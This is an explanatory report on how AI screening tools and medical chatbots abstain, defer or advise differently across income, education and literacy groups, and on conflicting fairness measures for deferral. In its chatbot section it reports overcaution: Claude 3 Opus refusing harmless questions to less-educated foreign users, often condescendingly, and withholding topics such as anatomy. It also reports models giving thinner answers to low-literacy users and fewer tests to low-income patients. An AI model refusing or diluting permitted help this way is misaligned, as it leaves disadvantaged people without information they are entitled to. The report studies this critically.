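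Among people whose photographs graders found unreadable, Retmarker flagged 48% in the most deprived fifth and 68% in the least deprived. Out of every 1,000 people screened, about 14 from the most deprived areas and 10 from the least deprived would have received an all-clear based on unreadable photographs. MONA and Remidio showed the reverse pattern, flagging fewer of these cases among the least deprived. Rudnicka and colleagues concluded that the systems showed no systematic bias by deprivation, which is fair for serious disease, but several products did handle unreadable photographs differently by deprivation.

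Many of these all-clears would be right. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first screening photographs were unreadable. At their next screening, 62% had no retinopathy, 10% had some and 28% still had unreadable images. The last group is the most worrying, because a system that never abstained could keep clearing them year after year.

An AI system in Indian public clinics almost never abstained. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders could not read the images of 50 out of 686 eyes, and 21 of those 50 eyes had cataracts. The AI rejected only four eyes, none of them with a cataract. Such a low rejection rate spares patients a journey, including some who need to make it.

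Rudnicka and colleagues recalculated the London results as if everyone with poor eyesight (6/12 or worse on a standard chart) also went to a human grader. For Artelus, the share of unreadable cases that reached a person rose to 89.1% in the most deprived fifth and 89.5% in the least deprived, which narrowed the gap from more than 9 points to 0.4. Under this rule, graders would have to check 56% of all visits instead of 50%.

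### How many patients complete the referral

When an abstention leads to a referral, the harm depends partly on how many patients attend the appointment. The best evidence comes from trials of patients referred for suspected disease, many of whom did not attend.

*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a randomised trial in Rwanda with 275 patients who needed referral. Of those who received an immediate AI result, 51.5% attended, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for human grading. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that patients screened with AI in a Tanzanian trial were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist. According to a Chinese news report, 焦作网's *AI辅助筛查有助于糖尿病患者及时接受眼科诊疗* (2026), 35.9% of people with confirmed referable disease in the AI group attended within eight weeks,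 compared with 18.2% in the comparison group.

The researchers in Tanzania think the difference came partly from timing. With AI, staff could explain the result face to face, while patients screened without it often waited weeks for a phone call. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* combined six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI-assisted screening. The uncertainty range was wide, from 1.18 to 3.03, and the review attributes much of the benefit to redesigning care around the AI.

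These results may not apply to abstentions. Patients told that their image was unreadable might be less likely to attend than patients told that it shows damage, because the news is less alarming, but this is an inference. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, another review, names the lack of data on unreadable images as a major limitation of the studies it covers, and says the dropout rate is therefore unknown.

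### The Johns Hopkins studies

The strongest evidence that AI screening can help disadvantaged patients in the United States comes from Johns Hopkins. In 2020 it began installing LumineticsCore, an AI system that gives a result without a doctor's review, in some of its primary care clinics. A study published in 2024 compared eye testing in a year before the change with a year after it, using records of more than 17,000 patients with diabetes from each year.

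Between 2019 and 2021, the share of patients tested rose from 46.1% to 54.5% at clinics that adopted the AI system and stayed at about 40% at the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, the increase was 7.6 points larger at the AI clinics. Among Medicaid patients at those clinics, testing rose by 13.7 points from 30.2%. A gap of about 8 points between patients from the least and most deprived quarters of neighbourhoods had closed by 2021. Testing rose by only 2.8 points among patients who did not speak English.

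These are large gains for poorer patients, but Johns Hopkins did not choose at random which clinics got the AI, and the period included the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic. The study counted patients as tested if they had either an AI exam or a specialist's exam. It did not measure how many patients saw a specialist after the AI referred them, so it can't show what happened to those with unreadable photographs.

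The second study, by Leong and colleagues, covered 3,745 adults who reached a specialist at the Johns Hopkins eye institute, 393 after an AI referral and 3,352 after a referral from a primary care clinician. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026), 64.9% of the AI-referred group were African American, compared with 44.4% of the clinician-referred group. A difference remained after the researchers adjusted for social and medical factors.

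The study included only people who had already attended, so it compares those who arrived by each route but doesn't show what share of referrals were completed. It also combines positive and non-diagnostic results. Leong and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and advise caution.

The findings on income are weaker still. Johns Hopkins Medicine reports that Medicaid coverage made no difference to attendance, but Medicaid patients made up only 0.8% of the AI group (about three people) and 0.6% of the other group (about twenty), too few to reveal a difference.

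Michael Abramoff, a co-author of both the 2024 and 2026 studies, is the founder and executive chairman of the manufacturer, according to Digital Diagnostics' *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*. The 2026 study discloses the connection. This tie is a reason to want independent replication, though it does not make the results wrong.

A randomised trial supports part of the Johns Hopkins findings, though it has the same tie. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the AI exam at a diabetes appointment completed it, while 22% of those given an ordinary referral had an eye exam. Only 64% of those with an abnormal AI result went on to see an eye-care provider.

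### Comparison with care without the system

Counting abstentions alone would miss the gain in testing at Johns Hopkins. The fairer comparison is with the care that the same patients would receive if the clinic did not have the system. Suppose that a US clinic without AI refers all its diabetic patients to a specialist for an annual eye exam, and that 30% of lower-income and 60% of higher-income patients attend. The clinic then starts to photograph everyone at their usual appointment. The AI can't read the photographs of 20% of lower-income and 10% of higher-income patients, and refers them to the specialist. The figures are invented, and they leave out referrals for suspected disease:

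| | Lower income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Examined without AI | 300 | 600 |
| Photographs that the AI can read | 800 | 900 |
| Referred because of an unreadable photograph | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, attend the specialist | 60 | 60 |
| Total examined with AI | 860 | 960 |
| Never examined after an abstention | 140 | 40 |

With the AI, the number of lower-income patients with an exam nearly triples, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 30 points to 10. The real gain would probably be smaller, since only about half of the patients at the Johns Hopkins clinics with AI were tested in 2021. The AI also abstains twice as often on lower-income patients, and 3.5 times as many of them drop out afterward. Someone who audited only the abstentions would find the system unfair, despite the gain in exams.

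In London the comparison is less favourable to the AI, because trained graders already read the photographs of everyone who attends. According to Rudnicka and colleagues, automated grading could reduce the graders' work by 26% to 77%. Patients might get faster results, but automated grading would not save them a journey or bring in people who now miss screening. If it cleared patients whose photographs a grader would have found unreadable, those patients would be worse off than they are now.

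## Chatbots that refuse or advise differently by education and income

Eye-screening software usually abstains because a photograph fails a quality check, but a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM) can abstain without any such check. It may refuse a question, reply "I don't know" or tell the user to see a doctor. It generates these replies the same way it generates an answer, based on its training and everything in the prompt, including anything the user has mentioned about themselves.

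A chatbot can refuse or change its advice without a calibrated confidence score, so a clinic may have no threshold to adjust. Researchers can sometimes calculate a score from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, but *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI does not release these probabilities for its reasoning models.

When a chatbot advises someone to see a doctor, it can be either answering or abstaining. "Go to hospital" is the right answer for someone who describes crushing chest pain, but "ask your doctor" is an abstention for someone who asks whether two common medicines are safe together, and that person may have to pay for a visit to find out.

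### Offering a model the option to abstain

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 LLMs on multiple-choice medical questions in which the right answer was replaced with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". The model was supposed to choose the replacement. On difficult cases from a medical journal, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so about 50% of the time when the replacement was "None of the above", 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Otherwise, it chose a wrong answer.

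The cases and the wrong answers stayed the same, so the difference came from the wording of the option. "I need assistance" is the closest of the three to deferral, and on average the models chose it least. When Guo and colleagues offered "None of the above" and "I don't know" together, the models chose "I don't know" in only 5% to 9% of cases, depending on the set of questions, and a wrong answer in 52% to 71%. Larger models were better at finding the right answer when it was among the options, but their ability to abstain did not improve as much.

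Machcha and colleagues removed important details from medical exam questions and added an option to abstain. Human reviewers judged that abstention was appropriate for 78% of the altered questions they checked, but the model abstained on only 13% of those. When it did abstain, the reviewers agreed 71% of the time, about as often as they would have if it had abstained at random (78%). The percentages fit a sample of 49 questions with seven abstentions, which is too few to show much about how well the model chose when to abstain.

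Giving the models the option to abstain generally raised their uncertainty much more than removing the details did. We can infer a risk for patients who leave things out or have gaps in their records, because an LLM may answer them almost as confidently as it would with the full history.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians and LLMs graded answers to medical questions and could abstain from grading. Physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder, but the pattern among LLMs varied by model. The paper warns that a wrong but definite grade gives no signal to send the case to a physician.

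These three tests varied the questions, the answer options or the grader. None compared abstention between patient groups, so they can't show whether an LLM abstains more often for people with less money or schooling.

### Biographies with more and less education

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on education. The researchers tested 2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions, using TruthfulQA's 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. Before each question, they placed a short biography of the user, varying education, English proficiency and country of origin. They told the model to choose one of the answers and counted a response that chose none as a refusal.

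To isolate education, the team wrote pairs of biographies that were otherwise nearly identical, one pair for a user from the United States and one for a user from Iran. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly:

| Model and questions | No biography | US, more education | US, less education | Iran, more education | Iran, less education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
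| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Only Claude was consistently less accurate for the less-educated user, by about 2 percentage points for the American and 11 to 26 points for the Iranian. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Llama did worse on SciQ with any of these biographies, and it did better for the less-educated American than for the more-educated one.

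GPT-4's accuracy on SciQ fell by 2 to 3 points for six other biographies in the study, all of less-educated users from the United States, Iran and China. In a separate comparison that also varied English proficiency, all three models were less accurate on TruthfulQA for less-educated users and for non-native speakers. Accuracy fell most for users who were both.

Refusals followed a different pattern. These are the percentages of questions refused, averaged over both sets:

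| Model | No biography | US, more education | US, less education | Foreign, more education | Foreign, less education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Claude's refusal rate tripled for users who were both foreign and less educated but did not rise for less-educated Americans, so the study doesn't show that low education alone leads to more refusals. Claude's lower accuracy for less-educated Americans probably came from wrong answers rather than refusals, which also counted against accuracy.

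Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found condescending or mocking language in 44% of the refusals to less-educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. The 2024 version of their paper quotes one refusal in which the reason given was that the terminology "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

In many such cases, Claude answered the same question correctly when the biography described a highly educated user or when there was no biography, so lack of knowledge can't explain those refusals. The team suggests that training on human ratings may reward a model for withholding information from people it might mislead, but they did not test this. Claude refused to discuss topics including anatomy and women's health with some less-educated users from Iran or Russia. These topics matter for medical use, although the questions were not clinical.

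### What users reveal without a biography

One objection is that few patients give a biography before asking a medical question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had GPT-4 write many of the biographies, in some cases by asking for a person who was "very uneducated". In the 2024 version of the paper, they acknowledge that such biographies are caricatures and may exaggerate the results. In the 2026 version, they report no systematic difference between generated and human-written biographies. But the human-written ones all came from PhD students, so this comparison can't show whether generated biographies exaggerate the results for less-educated users.

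Poole-Dayan and colleagues reply that some chatbots now store personal details between conversations, and that LLMs can infer a user's education from how they write. If spelling and phrasing have the same effect as a biography, a patient could get a worse answer without mentioning their education.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested how writing style affects the medical advice LLMs give. They took 61 generated cancer-patient messages and 147 health questions from Reddit, and changed the writing while aiming to keep the medical facts the same. Four LLMs then advised each patient, and the team recorded whether the advice was to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

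LLMs can give different advice when someone simply asks twice, so the team subtracted the changes that occurred when they reran the original messages. The figures below are the remaining increases, in percentage points, for advice about managing at home:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic or colloquial language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
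| Hesitant or anxious language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The last column covers only messages for which the team had a clinician's answer. Typing errors, perhaps the most obvious sign of limited schooling, changed the advice about as often as extra spaces did but hardly shifted it towards recommending less care. They did more harm in a separate test of diagnosis, lowering accuracy by about 7 points.

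The team meant the typing errors and extra spaces to represent people with limited English or little experience with technology, so applying the results to people with less education is an inference.

A follow-up paper, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five LLMs with ten physicians. This time the models tended to recommend too much care, and changes in tone or gender often made this worse. On cases where most physicians gave the same advice before and after the change, physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.

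Both studies found that writing style can change the advice, but they differ on the direction of the change. They tested mostly different models, and the earlier study used another LLM to extract the advice from longer replies. Unnecessary care also costs patients who lose pay to attend appointments.

### Newer models and low health literacy

Some later studies suggest that refusals have become less of a problem. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that newer model families generally refused fewer harmless requests, although newer versions of Google's Gemma refused more. The effects of describing the user varied by race, gender and religion. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), models were still less accurate for users described as having a low reading level. Claude's Sonnet models in particular sometimes directed these users to simpler material.

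Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of 2026 models, in *MIRA*. They used 60 low-risk health questions, such as the age limits for a vaccine, and worded each one as a person with high or low health literacy might. They also varied the language (English or Chinese), the formality and the framing, which produced 4,320 prompts. The five models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The models answered essentially every question, whoever seemed to be asking. But all five left out more important information when the wording suggested low health literacy. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is worse, these answers scored worse by an average of 0.12 points for oversimplification, 0.10 for missing content and 0.08 for a lack of practical next steps. Informal wording by itself did not make answers less complete. Medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230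 answers.

These differences are small, and another LLM did most of the scoring. The high-literacy questions also contained more medical terms and clearer context, which may have prompted fuller answers. The study did not repeat the biography experiment, and it excluded emergencies and other high-risk questions. The study is still reasonable evidence that the refusals in the 2024 models are not typical of newer ones on simple health questions. A less-educated patient may now be more likely to get a less complete answer than to be refused, and may not notice what is missing.

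### Different tests for different incomes

The main evidence on income comes from a study by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, described in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The researchers gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency department cases, repeated each case with 32 patient backgrounds while keeping the medical details the same, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

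The models recommended advanced tests such as CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled high-income, and more often advised no further testing for those labelled low-income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review that summarises the study, reports that the patterns held across all nine models and that no clinical guideline justified them.

The same review reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for cases labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, so they did not always recommend less care for disadvantaged patients.

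*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied a version of the test to OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that bases its answers on medical literature. In 100 cases, its advice on urgency, tests and treatment was consistent across 20 labels. But it recommended mental health screening in 78% to 87% of responses about unhoused patients, compared with 9% when the case had no label. The testing gap may therefore not affect every medical LLM, but a tool without that gap can still treat patients very differently in other decisions.

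Advising against a test is a different failure from abstaining, although the patient gets less help in both cases. Suppose two patients have the same abdominal pain, and a model recommends a CT scan for the one labelled high-income and no further tests for the one labelled low-income. The model has answered in both cases, so its coverage is 100% for both groups. If the second patient needed the scan, the mistake is a selective error. A refusal would at least have shown that someone else needed to decide, whereas "no further testing" gives the patient and the doctor a reason to stop looking for a cause.

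The difference between labels also doesn't show which patient got the right advice. If neither needed a scan, the model was wrong about the high-income patient, who would get an unnecessary test. Counting only refusals would show no difference between the two patients, whether or not they needed a scan.

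## Measures of unequal abstention and how they conflict

A model can abstain equally often for two groups and still make more mistakes about one of them. A group with more abstentions can also end up better off, if good clinicians take over its cases. Comparing groups therefore takes several measures, and these often disagree. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that the standard fairness tests in medical imaging don't account for deferral, and that fairness is missing from the standard tests of human-AI cooperation.

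### Five measures for each group

A comparison can start with each group's coverage and selective error. Selective error counts a missed illness and a false alarm equally, so a clinic also needs the false negative rate among answered cases. This is the share of sick patients the model calls healthy, counting only those for whom it gives an answer.

Suppose a model answers for 800 higher-income patients, of whom 80 are sick, and 600 lower-income patients, of whom 60 are sick. It misses 12 of the sick higher-income patients and 24 of the sick lower-income patients, so the false negative rates are 15% and 40%. If it also raises 28 false alarms in the higher-income group and 24 in the lower-income group, the selective error rates, which count both kinds of error among all answered patients, are 5% and 8%. The false negative rate excludes sick patients whom the model defers, so a model can lower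 its rate by deferring patients it would have missed, even if nobody finds their illness afterwards.

Total error also includes the deferred patients, as in the earlier formula:

total error = coverage × selective error + (1 − coverage) × fallback error

The fallback error is the error rate among deferred cases, and it should include patients who never return. Suppose a clinic defers 400 lower-income patients and 100 of them do not return, including 30 who are sick. If clinicians are wrong about 20% of the 300 who do return, they make 60 errors. Counting the 30 untreated sick patients as errors too brings the total to 90, so the fallback error is 22.5%. If the clinic checked only the patients who returned, it would record 20%.

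The remaining measure is the expected deferral burden:

expected deferral burden = deferral rate × average burden of one deferral

A model might defer on 20% of higher-income patients and 40% of lower-income patients. If each deferral takes two hours of a higher-income patient's time and five hours of a lower-income patient's, the average burdens are 0.4 and 2 hours per patient. The lower-income group then has twice the deferral rate but five times the average burden.

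### A worked example with 2,000 patients

Here are two invented groups of 1,000 patients each, all of whom return after a deferral:

| | Higher income | Lower income |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 80% | 60% |
| Selective error | 5% | 8% |
| Fallback error | 10% | 20% |
| Model's errors | 40 | 48 |
| Clinicians' errors on deferred cases | 20 | 80 |
| Total errors | 60 | 128 |
| Deferrals | 200 | 400 |
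| Errors if clinicians decided every case | 100 | 200 |

Clinicians make 80 of the 128 errors in the lower-income group, so a check of the model's answers alone would miss most of them.

Whether the model has made care more equal depends on the measure. The gap between the groups falls from 100 errors to 68, but the ratio of lower-income to higher-income patients' errors rises from 2.0 to 2.13. Lower-income patients avoid more errors (72, compared with 40), but these are a smaller share of the errors they had before (36%, compared with 40%). The ratio of right decisions moves closer to equality. Lower-income patients get 0.89 right decisions for every one that higher-income patients get without the model, and 0.93 with it. A study that reports only one of these measures can make the system look more or less fair, so it should also report the counts.

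The comparison assumes that clinicians would be wrong as often about all patients as about the deferred ones. In the wildlife and respiratory failure studies, people did better on the cases that were easy for the model. If clinicians were wrong about only 4% of the 800 higher-income patients for whom the model gives an answer, they would make 52 errors without the model (32 on those patients and 20 on the rest). The model would then increase the group's errors from 52 to 60.

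The burden of abstention also depends on what would have happened without the model. The model spares 600 lower-income patients a visit if every patient would otherwise have seen a specialist, but it adds 400 visits if a doctor would otherwise have decided without a referral.

### Changing one rate at a time

Suppose the clinic lowers the confidence threshold for lower-income patients until their coverage is also 80%. The 200 extra answers are less certain, and the group's selective error rises from 8% to 11%. The model now makes 88 errors and the clinicians 40. The total is still 128 because the model gets 40 of the 200 extra cases wrong, the same 20% error rate that clinicians would have had on them.

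The groups now have equal coverage, but the difference in selective error has doubled from 3 percentage points to 6. Deferrals, which patients would probably notice most, have fallen from 400 to 200. If a deferral harms a lower-income patient 0.3 times as much as an error, as in the earlier example of Chow's rule, the combined harm falls from the equivalent of 248 errors to 188. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If the model's errors are mostly missed illnesses and the clinicians' are mostly false alarms, the change could still do harm.

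Now suppose the clinic keeps the same threshold but improves the fallback, so that clinicians are wrong about 10% of deferred lower-income patients. The group's errors fall from 128 to 88. Its coverage and selective error stay the same, so anyone who looked only at those two measures would miss the improvement.

The clinic could also narrow the gap by making care worse for higher-income patients, which philosophers and fairness researchers call levelling down. With coverage at 80% for both groups, it could degrade the model's answers for the higher-income group until 11% of them were wrong. That group would then have 108 errors, only 20 fewer than the lower-income group. Improving the fallback leaves a gap of 28, so degrading the answers scores better by this measure, even though it adds 48 errors and helps nobody.

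### Why the measures cannot all be equal

A clinic generally can't give two groups equal coverage, equal selective error and equal total error if one group's cases are harder. Selective error changes with coverage differently in each group. In the example, at 80% coverage, the model is wrong in 5% of its answers for higher-income patients and 11% of its answers for lower-income patients. The lower-income group's selective error is still 8% at 60% coverage, so the clinic would have to reduce coverage further to bring it down to 5%. The clinic can equalise coverage or selective error by setting a separate threshold for each group, but it can equalise both only if the model is equally accurate for the two groups at some level of coverage. A single threshold may equalise neither, as with groups A and B in the margin example.

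Suppose such a level exists. If coverage and selective error are the same in both groups, the model's errors cancel when we subtract one group's total error from the other's:

difference in total error = (1 − coverage) × difference in fallback error

Total error is then equal only if the fallback is equally accurate for both groups or the model never abstains. People struggle with many of the same cases as models, so the fallback error will often be higher for the group with harder cases, even if that group's clinicians are just as skilled.

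Total errors can be equal when the other measures are not, since a better fallback can make up for a worse model. But a hospital can't reliably find the right thresholds from old records, because changing a threshold may change the fallback's error rate. In the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, people's accuracy depended on the mix of cases they received.

Similar conflicts arise with risk scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Chouldechova, proved that when an outcome is more common in one of two groups, a score generally cannot both be calibrated in each group and have equal error rates across them.

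### Equal set coverage and people's decisions

Another possible fairness standard is set coverage, the rate at which conformal sets contain the true answer. The target rate applies only to the average over all patients, so set coverage may differ between groups. Many researchers have proposed equalizing set coverage by calibrating a separate threshold for each group, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction.

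In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether equal set coverage leads to fairer decisions. They recruited 600 people online for three non-medical tasks. Participants judged occupation from a photograph shown for one second, occupation from a written biography, or emotion from a voice recording. Each person did 50 trials. The team randomly assigned people to work alone or with one of several kinds of prediction set, including sets from a pooled threshold and sets from group-specific thresholds.

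The team used an odds ratio to measure how much the sets helped with each group of people being judged. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so someone who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.34 would raise those odds to about 2, which means being right 67% of the time. Disparate impact is the highest odds ratio for any group divided by the lowest, so 1 means the sets helped equally with every group.

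| Task and groups | Thresholds | Largest gap in set coverage | Largest gap in average set size | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | Pooled | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | Group-specific | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | Pooled | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Group-specific | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Voices, by gender | Pooled | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1.01 |
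| | Group-specific | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 1.28 |

Group-specific thresholds made set coverage more equal in every task, but they also increased disparate impact. In the photograph task, compared with no help, pooled sets raised the odds of a right answer about an older person by 8%, while group-specific sets lowered them by 9%. For younger people, both kinds of set raised the odds by more than a third.

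Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to the length of the sets. The model was least accurate on photographs of older people, so it had to list more occupations to include the right one 90% of the time. A long list does little to help someone who has to choose one answer. Equalising set coverage shortens the lists for the easier groups, often to a single answer. The researchers therefore recommend equal set sizes as a better standard.

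The evidence for that recommendation is weaker than the evidence against equal set coverage. In the biography task, a non-conformal method that fixes the average set size gave women and men sets of almost the same length (a difference of 0.01), yet the disparate impact was 1.34, as high as with group-specific thresholds. In the photograph task, many of the odds ratios for single groups were not statistically significant. The direction of the effect was the same in all three tasks, but the participants were not clinicians, and none of the groups was defined by income or education.

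*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the test by replacing human participants with language models, which made it possible to compare five conformal methods on four datasets. On each dataset, methods with a smaller gap in set coverage tended to produce more unequal help, while methods with a smaller gap in set size produced more equal help. Results with language models matched those with people on which of two methods was less fair, but not on how much less fair it was. In the voice task, group-specific thresholds helped one group's odds 28% more than the other's with human participants, and 79% more with a language model. Cresswell also co-authored this study, so it is not independent confirmation.

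Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) found the same change in set sizes in medical images, although they did not test anyone's decisions. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* used about 16,600 photographs of 114 skin conditions, grouped by skin type. At a tolerated error of 10%, group-specific thresholds barely reduced the study's measure of disparity in set coverage, from 0.026 to 0.024, but raised the disparity in set size from 3.5 to 9.7. The lightest and darkest skin types had the largest sets.

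Lu and colleagues saw the longer sets as an advantage because they reflect real differences in uncertainty. A dermatologist might respond to a longer set by taking a biopsy, whereas Cresswell and colleagues' participants had to answer immediately. The value of a longer set therefore depends on what the clinician can do next. In a clinic without a dermatologist, it may only lead to a referral.

### Equal set coverage and equal set size

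Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* that equal set coverage and equal average set size generally can't both hold when groups differ.

They begin with a pooled threshold, under which the groups' deviations from the target balance out. If p is a group's share of all patients and e is its set coverage minus the target, then in a large sample:

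sum over all groups of p × e = 0

Suppose the target set coverage is 90%, and higher-income patients, who make up 80% of the total, have a set coverage of 92%. If overall coverage is exactly on target, lower-income patients must have a set coverage of 82%, because 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 82% = 90%. Their error rate would be 18%, more than twice the 8% rate for higher-income patients.

To equalise set coverage, the clinic has to raise the threshold for the group with harder cases, which adds answers to that group's sets. If those sets were already longer at a shared threshold, the difference in length can't disappear. If the clinic instead fixes one average length for both groups, between their two lengths, it has to remove answers from the harder group's sets and add answers to the easier group's. Set coverage then falls below the target in the harder group and rises above it in the easier one.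 Gao and colleagues conclude that the choice of thresholds determines where the inequality appears but does not remove it.

The conflict that the proof establishes is not always large. On the photographs of people at work, equalising set coverage changed the age groups' average set sizes by about 0.17 answers, and equalising set size changed their set coverage by about 2 percentage points. On the biographies, the changes were about 0.005 answers and 0.2 percentage points, and the model was so accurate that nearly every set contained one answer. This suggests that a clinic can shrink the conflict by making the model more accurate for the worse-served group, which changing the threshold cannot do.

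### Equal set coverage and equal deferral

When there are only two possible answers and no empty sets, the clinic defers the patients whose sets contain both answers. A group's average set size is therefore 1 plus its deferral rate, so the difference in average set size between two groups equals the difference in their deferral rates.

Suppose set coverage is 90% in both income groups, but the model gives one-answer sets to 80% of higher-income patients and 60% of lower-income patients, so it defers 20% and 40% of them. The clinic then equalizes deferral by lowering the threshold for the lower-income group until the model defers only 20% of those patients too. This adds 20 answers per 100 lower-income patients. If 6 of those are wrong, the group gets more wrong answers than before, and its set coverage falls from 90% to 84%.

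*The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* (2025), a preprint by Davut Emre Tasar, measured both gaps on six datasets about income, credit, reoffending and bank marketing. The groups were defined by sex, race or age. These are the gaps in percentage points:

| Dataset | Set-coverage gap, pooled | Set-coverage gap, group-specific | Deferral gap, pooled | Deferral gap, group-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
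| ACS Income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Adult (income) | 5.0 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 12.9 |
| Bank Marketing | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 10.8 |
| German Credit | 3.5 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 24.7 |
| Taiwan Credit | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 7.7 |

Group-specific thresholds widened the deferral gap on every dataset but narrowed the set-coverage gap on only two. The preprint reports that the set-coverage gap fell by 26% on average, but a simple average of the six rows falls by only about 6%. In these tests, then, the clinic would often have made deferral less equal without making set coverage more equal. German Credit had the worst result and the smallest test set, with 200 people.

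Tasar also shows that a common fairness check would not detect the change. Equalised odds compares groups' false positive and false negative rates, usually based on the model's best answer for each case. The thresholds affect who decides a case but not the model's best answer, so these rates stayed the same while the deferral gap more than doubled on some datasets.

According to Tasar's preprint, a higher deferral rate can protect people if the reviewers are good, or burden them if the reviewers are slow or biased. Tasar simulated the reviewers and usually made them equally accurate for everyone. When they were instead right 85% of the time for the group with more deferrals and 95% for the other, group-specific thresholds made the gap in final accuracy up to 2.2 times as large.

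### Twelve groups by race and education

The conformal study closest to this topic, *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (Rafe and Das, 2026), concerns opinions about AI rather than health. Rafe and Das used a Pew Research Center survey of 4,591 US adults to predict how each person would rate AI's expected impact on a five-point scale. They divided people into 12 groups, using four categories of race and ethnicity and three levels of education, and repeated the test on 100 random splits of the data.

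With a pooled threshold, Rafe and Das's best model had an overall set coverage of 90.5%, just above the 90% target. But the coverage gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups averaged 13.5 percentage points across splits. Group-specific thresholds widened this gap to 14.7 points and made the sets slightly longer, and Rafe and Das conclude that they are not a dependable remedy.

The detailed results also support a more favourable reading, that group-specific thresholds made set coverage more equal across groups. If we average each group's coverage over the 100 splits before comparing groups, coverage ranges from 86.7% to 92.3% with the pooled threshold, a gap of 5.6 points. With group-specific thresholds, it ranges from 89.7% to 93.5%, a gap of 3.8 points.

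The two calculations differ because some groups were very small. The smallest had only 32 people for setting its threshold and about as many for testing it. With 31 people in a test, chance alone gives 90% coverage a standard error of about 5 points. Comparing the best and worst of 12 groups in each split picks out the largest of these chance errors, so much of the 13.5-point gap is probably noise. Averaging each group's coverage over the splits before comparing groups removes most of this noise and leaves the differences that persist across splits.

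Both figures are useful to a hospital. The average over many splits is better evidence of whether a method favours some groups. But a hospital usually sets its thresholds once, from one sample of patients, and any chance error in that sample affects the patients it treats. For Black college graduates, with 45 people for calibration, separate thresholds raised average set coverage from 86.7% to 92.5% and increased the average set size by 0.44 answers.

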